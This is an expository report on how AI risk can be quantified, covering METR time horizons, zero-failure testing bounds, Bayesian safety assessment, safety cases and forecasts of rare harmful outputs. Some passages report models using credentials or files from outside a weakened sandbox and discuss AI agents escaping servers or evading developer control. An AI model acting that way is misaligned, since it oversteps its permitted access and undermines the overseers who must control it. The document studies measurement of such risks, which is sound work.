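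METR replaced the suite on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

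The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The confidence intervals for individual models widened by only 14%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is as expected, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. The stable trend is useful for following progress, but a safety threshold set at, say, 40 hours depends on the level of the horizon.

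None of these checks covers work outside the suite. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions, whereas most jobs involve other people and a lot of background knowledge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style figures with data that OpenAI and Google have released on work inside their companies. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. These estimates are reconstructions from another capability index, not METR's measurements, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Still, a gap anywhere near that size is much wider than METR's confidence intervals, which don't account for kinds of task missing from the suite. In Szabó's terms, those tasks lie outside the domain of calibration.

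### Ord's constant failure rate

A time horizon gives one point on a curve, and safety questions are usually about another part of it, where failures are rare. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get from one to the other, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Suppose an agent has the same small chance of ruining the task in every minute of human working time that the task contains. Its probability of success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon h as the half-life:

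p(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h), where λ = ln 2 / h

Here λ is the failure rate, which is about 5.8% per hour for a 12-hour horizon. A natural explanation for this reading is that a long task is a chain of steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the whole task fail. The reading also implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth.

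Ord's model needs only one constant per AI, which counts in its favour because a similarly simple model did best in METR's tests. METR fitted various curves and scored them on families of tasks it had held back. The best was a logistic curve with a single slope shared by every AI. Giving each AI its own slope added noise that outweighed the benefit. A Weibull survival curve, which treats an agent's failure as a death, did about as well as METR's usual logistic curve. Ord's model is the Weibull curve with its exponent fixed at 1.

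That leaves open whether the exponent is 1, and several findings suggest that it is lower. METR's usual fit put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon, while Ord's model predicts nearly four hours. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 80% figure is sensitive to the choice of fitted curve. The most favourable figures among METR's alternatives would bring the ratio to roughly a quarter, which is close to the third that Ord's model predicts.

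Repeated attempts at the same task are harder to reconcile with a constant rate. METR's page describes how a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on around a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt succeeded independently with the probability that Ord's model gives for the task's length, then over six attempts the agent would succeed every time on at most about one task in fifteen, and the same limit would apply to failing every time. So much of the uncertainty for this agent was about which tasks it could do at all, and repeating the same task revealed little more.

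Nguyen and Fithian found a further problem when they estimated from the data how difficulty for an AI rises with human time. Their fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so an AI should do almost as well on half-hour tasks as on two-minute ones. Under a constant failure rate, an AI with a four-minute horizon (their figure for GPT-4) would succeed on 71% of two-minute tasks and fewer than 1% of half-hour ones. Human time is evidently a poor measure of exposure in that range.

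Ord's constant failure rate could still hold within each task. If some tasks have high rates and others low, the average rate across many tasks falls as tasks get longer, because the agents that have not yet failed are disproportionately on the easy ones. A Weibull curve with an exponent below 1 has a failure rate that falls in this way. The choice of curve makes a large difference to estimates of rare failures. The table uses round figures close to those for Opus 4.6, a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours. The logistic and Weibull curves pass through both points, and Ord's passes through only the first.

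| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Logistic | 1.2 hours | 21 seconds | about half a second |
| Weibull, exponent 0.49 | 1.2 hours | 8 seconds | under a tenth of a second |

The shortest tasks in METR's suite take people about a second, so the last two entries in the final column are shorter than any task in the suite. At 99%, the answers already differ by a factor of about 80, although all three curves give the same 12-hour figure. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon for this sort of reason. Measuring one would require many more tasks, the tasks would have to be very short, and a few broken ones could dominate the result.

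A more basic obstacle to using time horizons as forecasts of harm is that METR counts it as a failure when an agent doesn't do what it was asked to do. If someone asks an agent to break into a hospital's network, failure prevents harm, and a longer time horizon makes harm more likely. A time horizon can supply at most one part of a harm forecast, the chance that an attack succeeds once someone has directed an AI to attempt it. Scenario models try to supply the rest.

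### What laws require and what developers publish

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework that defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explains how they assess them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. None of these duties requires a probability, so a developer could comply using only prose.

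The law will produce some data, however. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised yearly summaries. These could supply the numerator of a failure rate, but the denominator is missing because the law doesn't require anyone to report the number of queries, tasks or system-years over which the incidents occurred.

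The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the EU has presented no specific method for calculating it, from the original impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines. Under the Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues), signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk, but they can choose the format. An estimate may be a word such as "moderate", a cell in a grid that pairs "unlikely" with "high impact", or a range of percentages beside a range of damage in euros. The last format is close to a failure statement, but signatories don't have to use it.

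Developers publish their risk ratings mostly as words and levels. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its Claude Mythos 5.2 model as low, according to Help Net Security. In an October 2025 pilot report on the older Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had called a similar risk very low but not completely negligible. A reader can guess that "low" means more risk than "very low", but not whether it means twice as much or a hundred times as much.

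Anthropic does publish numbers for behaviour it can test. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computer environment for testing), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. That result has a defined failure and a unit of exposure, the scenario. But the failure is far less serious than a catastrophe, and moving from the 3.1% to the "low" requires judgement about what a model would do with the files and who would stop it.

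OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses capability levels rather than probabilities. It ties safeguards to whether a model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. A capability level doesn't measure how often someone will misuse the capability, so two models at the same level could carry quite different risks if one has ten users and the other a billion.

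None of these ratings has all five parts of a failure statement. They usually name a failure and some conditions but leave out the exposure and the number.

### Whether numbers would help

The main argument for numbers is that words hide large disagreements. Suppose two developers each describe their model's yearly risk of catastrophe as low, but one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 100,000. Ten models with independent risks of 1 in 100 would give nearly a 10% chance of at least one catastrophe a year, while ten with risks of 1 in 100,000 would give a chance of about 1 in 10,000. A government would want to treat these situations differently, but it cannot calculate a combined risk from the word "low" or check that word against later events.

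Asking for a number also forces people to specify what it refers to. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a 40% chance of rain, which is ambiguous until the forecaster defines the event. A 1% risk from an AI model is ambiguous in the same way. It could be the risk per year or over the model's lifetime, and it could cover only the developer's own copies or all copies, whoever runs them. Gasiola and colleagues also warn of "risk hacking", in which companies allowed to choose how they measure risk pick a method that puts their systems in a lower category.

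But a company can manipulate a number just as it can a word. It can quote risk per query instead of per year, pick the harm with the higher threshold, or test with attackers who make little effort. Readers may then trust a figure with a decimal point more than they would have trusted the word "low". Even a well-documented number can be misread. METR publishes its definitions, data and code, but people still mistake its time horizon for the time that an AI can work alone, and METR corrects this at the top of its list of frequently asked questions.

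A stronger objection is that the probabilities don't exist in any usable form. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, a supervised student paper that draws on the regulation scholar Julia Black, argues that some AI technologies pose deep uncertainties in which neither the probability nor the impact can be calculated. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) take a more moderate view in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describing a "lack of stable scientific consensus" in a fast-changing field and calling existing frameworks for anticipating misuse immature. Marta Ziosi was also one of the vice-chairs who drafted the EU Code, so the Code may accept words instead of numbers because its drafters thought little could be calculated.

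The objection holds for single figures such as "0.3% a year", which nobody can derive from present evidence. It is a weaker argument for using words such as "low" instead. A company that releases a model has decided that the risk is acceptable, and calling the risk "low" doesn't make that decision any better founded. A wide interval can express ignorance more honestly than a single figure or a word. Someone who believes that the yearly risk lies anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50 can say so, and readers will learn that the danger might be serious and that the evidence is thin.

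With an interval that wide, the main question is which end to use, and that depends on the decision. A firm that wants Opus 4.6 to do a ten-hour job unsupervised should look at the lower end of its horizon, 5.3 hours, and probably at the 80% horizon too. An evaluator worried that the same model could carry out a 40-hour cyberattack should look at the upper end, 66 hours. For a probability of harm, the cautious figure is the upper bound, as it was for the hinged frame.

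A model that nobody has tested much will have a high upper bound, even if it is harmless. A developer with a bound of 2% could fairly complain that the figure mostly reflects the lack of testing, and a regulator who used upper bounds alone would find nearly every new model unacceptable. Publishing a central estimate beside the bound would help, since the gap between them shows how much of the 2% comes from missing evidence.

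Lower bounds are easier to establish than upper bounds. A model that completes a dangerous task under observation has shown that it can do it, and METR could say "at least 16 hours" about Mythos Preview even though it had only a handful of longer tasks. But a regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough needs an upper bound, and the evidence for that has to come largely from trials in which nothing went wrong.

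## How much can testing without a failure prove?

When a fatigue specimen outlasts its test, the engineer can still use the result by calculating the probability of surviving that long. If a system never fails in testing, all of its results are of this kind, and they put an upper bound on its failure rate of about three divided by the number of tests. Such testing can support a claim of "below 1 in 1,000", but not the much lower rates that aviation demands of flight controls or that a regulator might want for AI catastrophes. An assessor who already has grounds to trust the system can claim a lower rate, but such grounds are hard to find for AI.

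### The bound from zero failures

Suppose each test fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the rest. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the tester rules out any p that would have made a clean record unlikely, meaning a chance of 5% or less:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1/1,000, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so it takes 2,995 tests without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. A system that fails once in 1,000 tests on average would still get through 2,000 tests without a failure 13.5% of the time.

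When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) describes it as very accurate for large n, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had a particular disaster. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

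The bound assumes that the tests resemble real use, that p stays the same, and that somebody notices every failure. If a grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Measuring exposure in queries instead of years doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. To be 95% confident that a system's yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1%, a regulator needs about 300 years of operation without a catastrophe. For a model that receives a million queries a day, a 1% yearly chance is equivalent to a per-query probability of about 1 in 36 billion. Demonstrating that the probability is below this level takes about 109 billion queries without a catastrophe, or about 300 years of traffic.

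### Ultra-high reliability

A well-known requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years. But by the rule of three, demonstrating through testing that an airliner meets the requirement would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

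Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, look for ways around this, such as testing many copies at once. For a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, they calculate that the first failure would take 1.1 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. Fault-tolerant flight computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

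Faster testing shortens the wait for a failure in some systems. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait drops to 1.3 years. A flight control system already handles about ten inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time. AI developers benefit more, since they can run thousands of copies of a model on test queries around the clock, but someone still has to judge the answers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether each output was correct, can be trusted.

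Another approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli analyse, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would also take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures show up first, so the remaining faults are harder to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

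Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two fail together only about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. They found far more shared failures than there would be if failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for everybody.

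Testing also cannot show that failures are independent when they are very rare. Butler and Finelli imagine software versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours, with joint failures once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. The same mistake is possible with AI safeguards, because multiplying the failure rates of a model's refusals, an input filter and an output filter is valid only if a request that gets past one is no more likely to get past the others.

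A Bayesian calculation gives much the same answer as the rule of three. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of no failure in the next t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another 1,000 hours is 50%, and the probability of surviving another million is about 1 in 1,000. For an observer to give a system a 50% chance of surviving another billion hours, they must already have seen it run for a billion hours without a failure.

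These arguments limit what anyone can prove before deployment, so engineers could still build a system that is more reliable than they can prove. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, and the evidence came from very many switches in use. An AI developer could collect evidence the same way, but only by exposing the public to the risk it was trying to measure. The limit on what can be proved depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can do. Littlewood and Strigini deny having set the universal limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 that some readers attribute to them.

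### Driverless cars

The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe. The zero-failure formula gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

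At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, according to Fortune (2016). Even with no deaths, that record could rule out only fatality rates more than about 200 times the human rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's figure as 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement, but objects that the calculation relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which follows directly from (1 − p)^n.

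Road deaths are a fairly easy case, because the rate for human drivers is known and deaths are common enough to count. AI catastrophes have no comparable baseline.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

All these calculations ignore anything the assessor knew before the tests. Ordinary Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but it requires a prior distribution that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody has evidence that detailed, so the analyst usually picks a convenient one. When no test fails, the data are too weak to correct a bad choice.

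*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor commits to a single claim, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no more than 1 in 10,000." Infinitely many priors fit that claim. The method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final conclusion, so every other prior that fits the claim gives at least as much.

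If no test has failed, the worst prior puts all its probability on just two failure rates. The 90% sits at exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest rate the claim allows. The other 10% sits just above the bound that the assessor wants to establish, where a bad system is most likely to pass the tests. With prior confidence θ in a goal ε, and n clean tests, the confidence that the rate is below a bound b is at least

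θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Take θ = 0.9, ε = 1/10,000, b = 1/1,000 and n = 1,000. A system at the goal passes every test with probability 0.905, and one at the bound does so with probability 0.368. The result is

0.9 × 0.905 / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 0.814 / 0.851 ≈ 96%

The assessor would reach 95% after 830 failure-free tests, compared with 2,995 under the classical formula. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues, who find that fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough in the same case. However, only the Bayesian 95% is a probability that the failure rate is below the bound.

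Most of the 96% comes from the prior claim, because the assessor was already at least 90% confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000. The same 1,000 tests give only 71% if the prior confidence is 50%, and 99.6% if it is 99%.

For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues consider an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. This assessor needs 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as humans. With only 10% prior confidence, the assessor needs 476 million miles, well above RAND's 275 million. No amount of fatality-free driving can support a bound below a hundredth of the human fatality rate, because the assessor's initial claim allows the true rate to be exactly that.

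A failure greatly reduces confidence. If one of the 1,000 tests in the example fails, and the assessor will rule out only failure rates below 1 in a million, the guaranteed confidence drops from 96% to about 2%. In the worst case, the 90% probability is now all at a failure rate of 1 in a million, and a system with that rate would hardly ever fail in 1,000 tests.

### Correlated tests

The calculations so far treat each test as new information. In practice, failures often cluster, because similar inputs arrive together or one error corrupts the system's memory and causes more. A whole set of tests can also be too easy.

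*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor express doubt about whether tests are independent. Its model adds λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another. If λ equals the failure probability p, the tests are independent. If λ is larger than p, failures cluster, and at λ = 1 every test repeats the result of the first. In that case, a system with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of passing every test, no matter how many it takes.

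The table applies this model to the example above, with a 5% prior probability that the tests are positively correlated.

| Failure-free tests | Confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, independent tests | The same, with 5% doubt about independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 92% |
| 2,200 | 98% | 93% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 47% |

With the doubt included, confidence peaks at 93% and then falls, even though nothing has failed. A system that fails once in 10,000 tests should fail about three times in 30,000, and has only a 5% chance of never failing. A broken grader or a set of identical tests would give a clean record every time. A longer clean record is therefore stronger evidence that the tests cannot detect failures.

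The fall depends on the worst-case prior, which gives the good system a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. An assessor who thinks the system may have no faults can avoid it. If the assessor starts out 70% confident that there are no faults, and the doubt about independence is again 5%, confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 keeps rising but never exceeds 93%. A very simple shutdown system at a nuclear plant could plausibly have no faults, but a large neural network could not. Salako and Zhao also find that a few scattered failures can eventually support more confidence than none, because they show that the tests can fail.

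Repeated runs of an AI model can be correlated, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a developer runs 100 harmful requests 100 times each and sees no failure. If the 10,000 runs are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.03% per request. If the model's response to a given request is always safe or always unsafe, the runs amount to only 100 tests, and the bound is about 3%. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that models may fall between these two cases, since repeated attempts gave the same result on about two-thirds of the tasks in one range of lengths.

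A thousand copies of a model can still provide a thousand useful tests if each gets a different request drawn from real use. But the copies count as only one specimen of a design, so passing every test doesn't show that the developer's next model will be safe. By contrast, an engineer who runs fatigue tests on 85 pieces of aluminium does learn something about the 86th.

### Coarse failure records

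Once failures occur, the way they are recorded matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that decides whether a driverless car should intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. A detailed record counts these two kinds of failure separately, while a coarse one gives only the total.

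If there are no failures, a record that gives the type of each failure supports the same confidence as a coarse record that only counts them. After one failure, the two can support very different levels of confidence. Suppose the assessor has set a lowest plausible rate for all failures together, but not for each type. If the detailed record shows one false alarm, the worst-case prior can be one in which a good monitor never raises false alarms. The alarm then rules out that this monitor is good, and confidence falls to zero permanently. With the coarse record, the assessor can't tell which type of failure occurred, and a finite run of operation without failures restores 95% confidence.

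Less information therefore produces a more reassuring answer, even though both calculations use the worst prior available. Salako and Muhammad warn that such claims may be dangerously optimistic. The permanent zero is an extreme result that disappears if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure.

The same problem could affect the yearly incident summaries that California will publish under SB 53. If a summary gives only a total, readers can't tell how many incidents involved a stolen copy of a model and how many involved a model that evaded its developer's control. A forecast based on the total could underestimate the risk of one of these kinds of incident.

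### Where a prior claim about AI could come from

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests basing the prior for driverless cars on a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. The backup needn't use machine learning, so engineers can check it by conventional methods. They can then ask what share of similar systems, after similar checks, proved free of safety faults in long use.

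Some AI safeguards, such as a switch that cuts a server's network connection, are simple enough that they could support a prior claim about an AI agent escaping from its server. They are less useful against harmful advice, because deciding whether an answer would help someone build a weapon usually takes another machine-learning model, which can also fail.

A developer's track record is another possible source. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would justify the 90% in the example. But a success here means a model whose failure rate is known to be below 1 in 10,000, and establishing that by testing alone takes about 30,000 independent tests per model without a failure. The formula also assumes that the models come from the same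 process, but developers keep changing their training methods, and each new model can do things the last one couldn't. Littlewood and Strigini complain that software engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two products are, and AI developers don't seem to have one either.

Expert judgement can fill the gap, and there are formal methods for collecting it. Salako and Muhammad mention that American studies of nuclear risk have used these methods, and they advise assessors to repeat the calculation with every prior value that seems defensible. For an AI model, the defensible range may well include both 50% and 99%. The 1,000 tests above would then support anything from 71% to 99.6%.

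Developers can also release a system gradually. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal for driverless cars in which the safe operation of a small fleet justifies a larger one. Gradual release should work for harms that occur in proportion to use, but it gives little warning of a catastrophe that needs only one capable attacker.

### Putting a probability on a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, in which smaller claims and evidence support a top-level claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate the probability that the top-level claim is true. They used a published template for arguing that a model cannot do serious harm through cyberattacks.

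Barrett and colleagues worked through one fragment of a safety case, the claim that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. For the claim to hold, the developer must detect the attack within a day, update the safety case within five days and switch the model off within one more. Together with the assumptions that link these steps to the evidence, the fragment has seven parts. If all seven must hold and they are independent, the probability of the claim is the product of their probabilities. Barrett and colleagues chose illustrative values between 60% and 90% for the parts, which give the claim a probability of about 17%.

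For the whole fragment to reach 95%, each of its seven parts needs a probability of about 99.3%, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Adding up the doubts about each part, which doesn't assume independence, gives almost the same requirement. This is severe, because by the formula for track records, a developer would need about 135 successful shutdowns in a row, in realistic conditions, to be 99.3% sure that the next one would succeed. The fragment is also only a small part of the full case.

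Barrett and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method to generate probabilities for claims about future events. In this method, experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise. Their 50 experts were all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. This result only weakly supports using the panel on a safety case, because calibration doesn't require much knowledge, as the crude weather rule for Norman showed. The questions were also not about AI shutdowns. And because the 50 experts share one set of weights, their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

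Adding any uncertain claim lowers a safety case's total score, so a thorough case can score worse than a careless one. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the method allows analysts to adjust the results by hand, which makes the results more subjective. In their safety-case templates for machine-learning systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) say that the "calculus of confidence" is still a research topic. None of these figures includes the chance that the argument as a whole is mistaken.

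Barrett and colleagues still think looking for numbers is worthwhile, because it exposes weak points in the argument. They also suggest supporting a claim with several different arguments, so that it still has support if one fails. If two arguments are each 90% likely to hold and fail independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one holds. If both rely on the same test results, that chance could be little better than 90%.

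## Can rare harmful outputs be forecast from small samples?

If a model passes all of a thousand tests, the rule of three excludes only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. That calculation treats every pass alike, but a developer can learn more from the same tests by measuring how close each query came to producing a harmful output and extrapolating from the nearest misses. Anthropic researchers used this method to make forecasts for a hundred times as many queries, and 86% of them were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method works only if the later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and it predicts harmful text, not the damage that text might do.

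### From near misses to a forecast

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability. They try to predict, from a much smaller test set, the highest elicitation probability among the n queries that a model receives in use.

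They begin by converting each query's elicitation probability p to a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A straight line drawn through probabilities would eventually go above 100%. Using the score avoids this, because the score has no upper limit and always converts back to a probability between 0% and 100%.

They then take the ten highest scores in the test set and estimate what share S of all queries would score higher than each one. With 1,000 test queries, this share is about 1 in 1,000 for the top score and about 1 in 100 for the tenth. Through these ten points they fit a straight line:

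log S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. The forecast for n queries is the score Q that one query in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, and log(1/n) equals −log n, so

−log n = aQ + b, which gives Q = −(log n + b)/a

The forecast probability is then e^(−e^(−Q)).

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. If we write these probabilities as 10^−k, k is 6 for the first and 4 for the second. If the scores follow a straight line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides k by the same factor, here 1.5.

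| Number of queries | k | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues print log n − b in their formula, but the derivation gives log n + b. The minus sign must be a slip, because in the example it would put the worst of 1,000 queries at 99%, when the measured figure is 1 in 10,000. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the plus sign.

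Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel family, has a tail that is straight on this kind of plot, but the theory doesn't show that elicitation scores belong to it. Jones and colleagues argue that they do by analogy with the steady improvement of language models during training, but the main evidence is that the line often fits.

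The forecast is sensitive to the few data points it is based on. Tripling the one-in-1,000 probability in the example would raise the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to 6%, and cutting it to a third would lower the forecast to 0.3%. Chance alone could easily move the top score of a small test set that much.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues define the worst-query risk as the elicitation probability of the worst query, which is 1.7% in the example. It is a rough measure of how likely the best attempt at misuse is to succeed.

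The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. At a threshold of 10%, the line in the example gives a share of about one query in 2.6 million. A developer might care about this share because anyone who finds such a query can get the harmful answer in a handful of tries.

The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output if each of the n queries is asked once:

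1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For 100,000 queries in the example, this is roughly 10%, several times the risk from the worst query, because the small risks from thousands of queries add up. A model can therefore be likely to produce a harmful output even when no single query reliably produces one.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues chose 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics for their misuse experiments. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each, all meant to elicit a particular fact. The researchers split these queries into small test sets and large "deployment" sets to compare each forecast with the actual result. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, which had not been trained to refuse. For the worst-query forecasts, test sets held 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment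 sets 10,000 to 90,000.

Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word within it, because calculating that takes only one run of the model. The comparison method, a log-normal baseline, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The study gives average errors in powers of ten, which the table converts to factors.

| Forecast | Typical error, straight line | Typical error, log-normal baseline |
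|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, misuse | factor of 50 | factor of 240 |
| Behaviour frequency, misuse | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, misuse | factor of 20 | factor of 330 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned actions | factor of 11 | factor of 12,500 |

The straight line clearly beats the bell curve, which lets the many harmless queries in the middle determine the shape of the tail.

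Across all the worst-query settings for misuse, 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The higher figure of 86% covers forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, whereas the 72% also includes forecasts from as few as 100. If the typical error of a factor of 50 describes the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Many of these misses would matter little in practice, because the probability of one exact sentence is usually tiny. A forecast of one in a billion can be wrong by a factor of 2,500 without either the forecast or the true probability being alarming.

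For safety, underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time with the straight line and 72% of the time with the bell curve. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the straight line tends to err on the cautious side. Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this bias to how the method assigns probabilities to the top scores. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but on the logarithmic scale that score is on average a little rarer, which tilts the fitted line towards higher forecasts.

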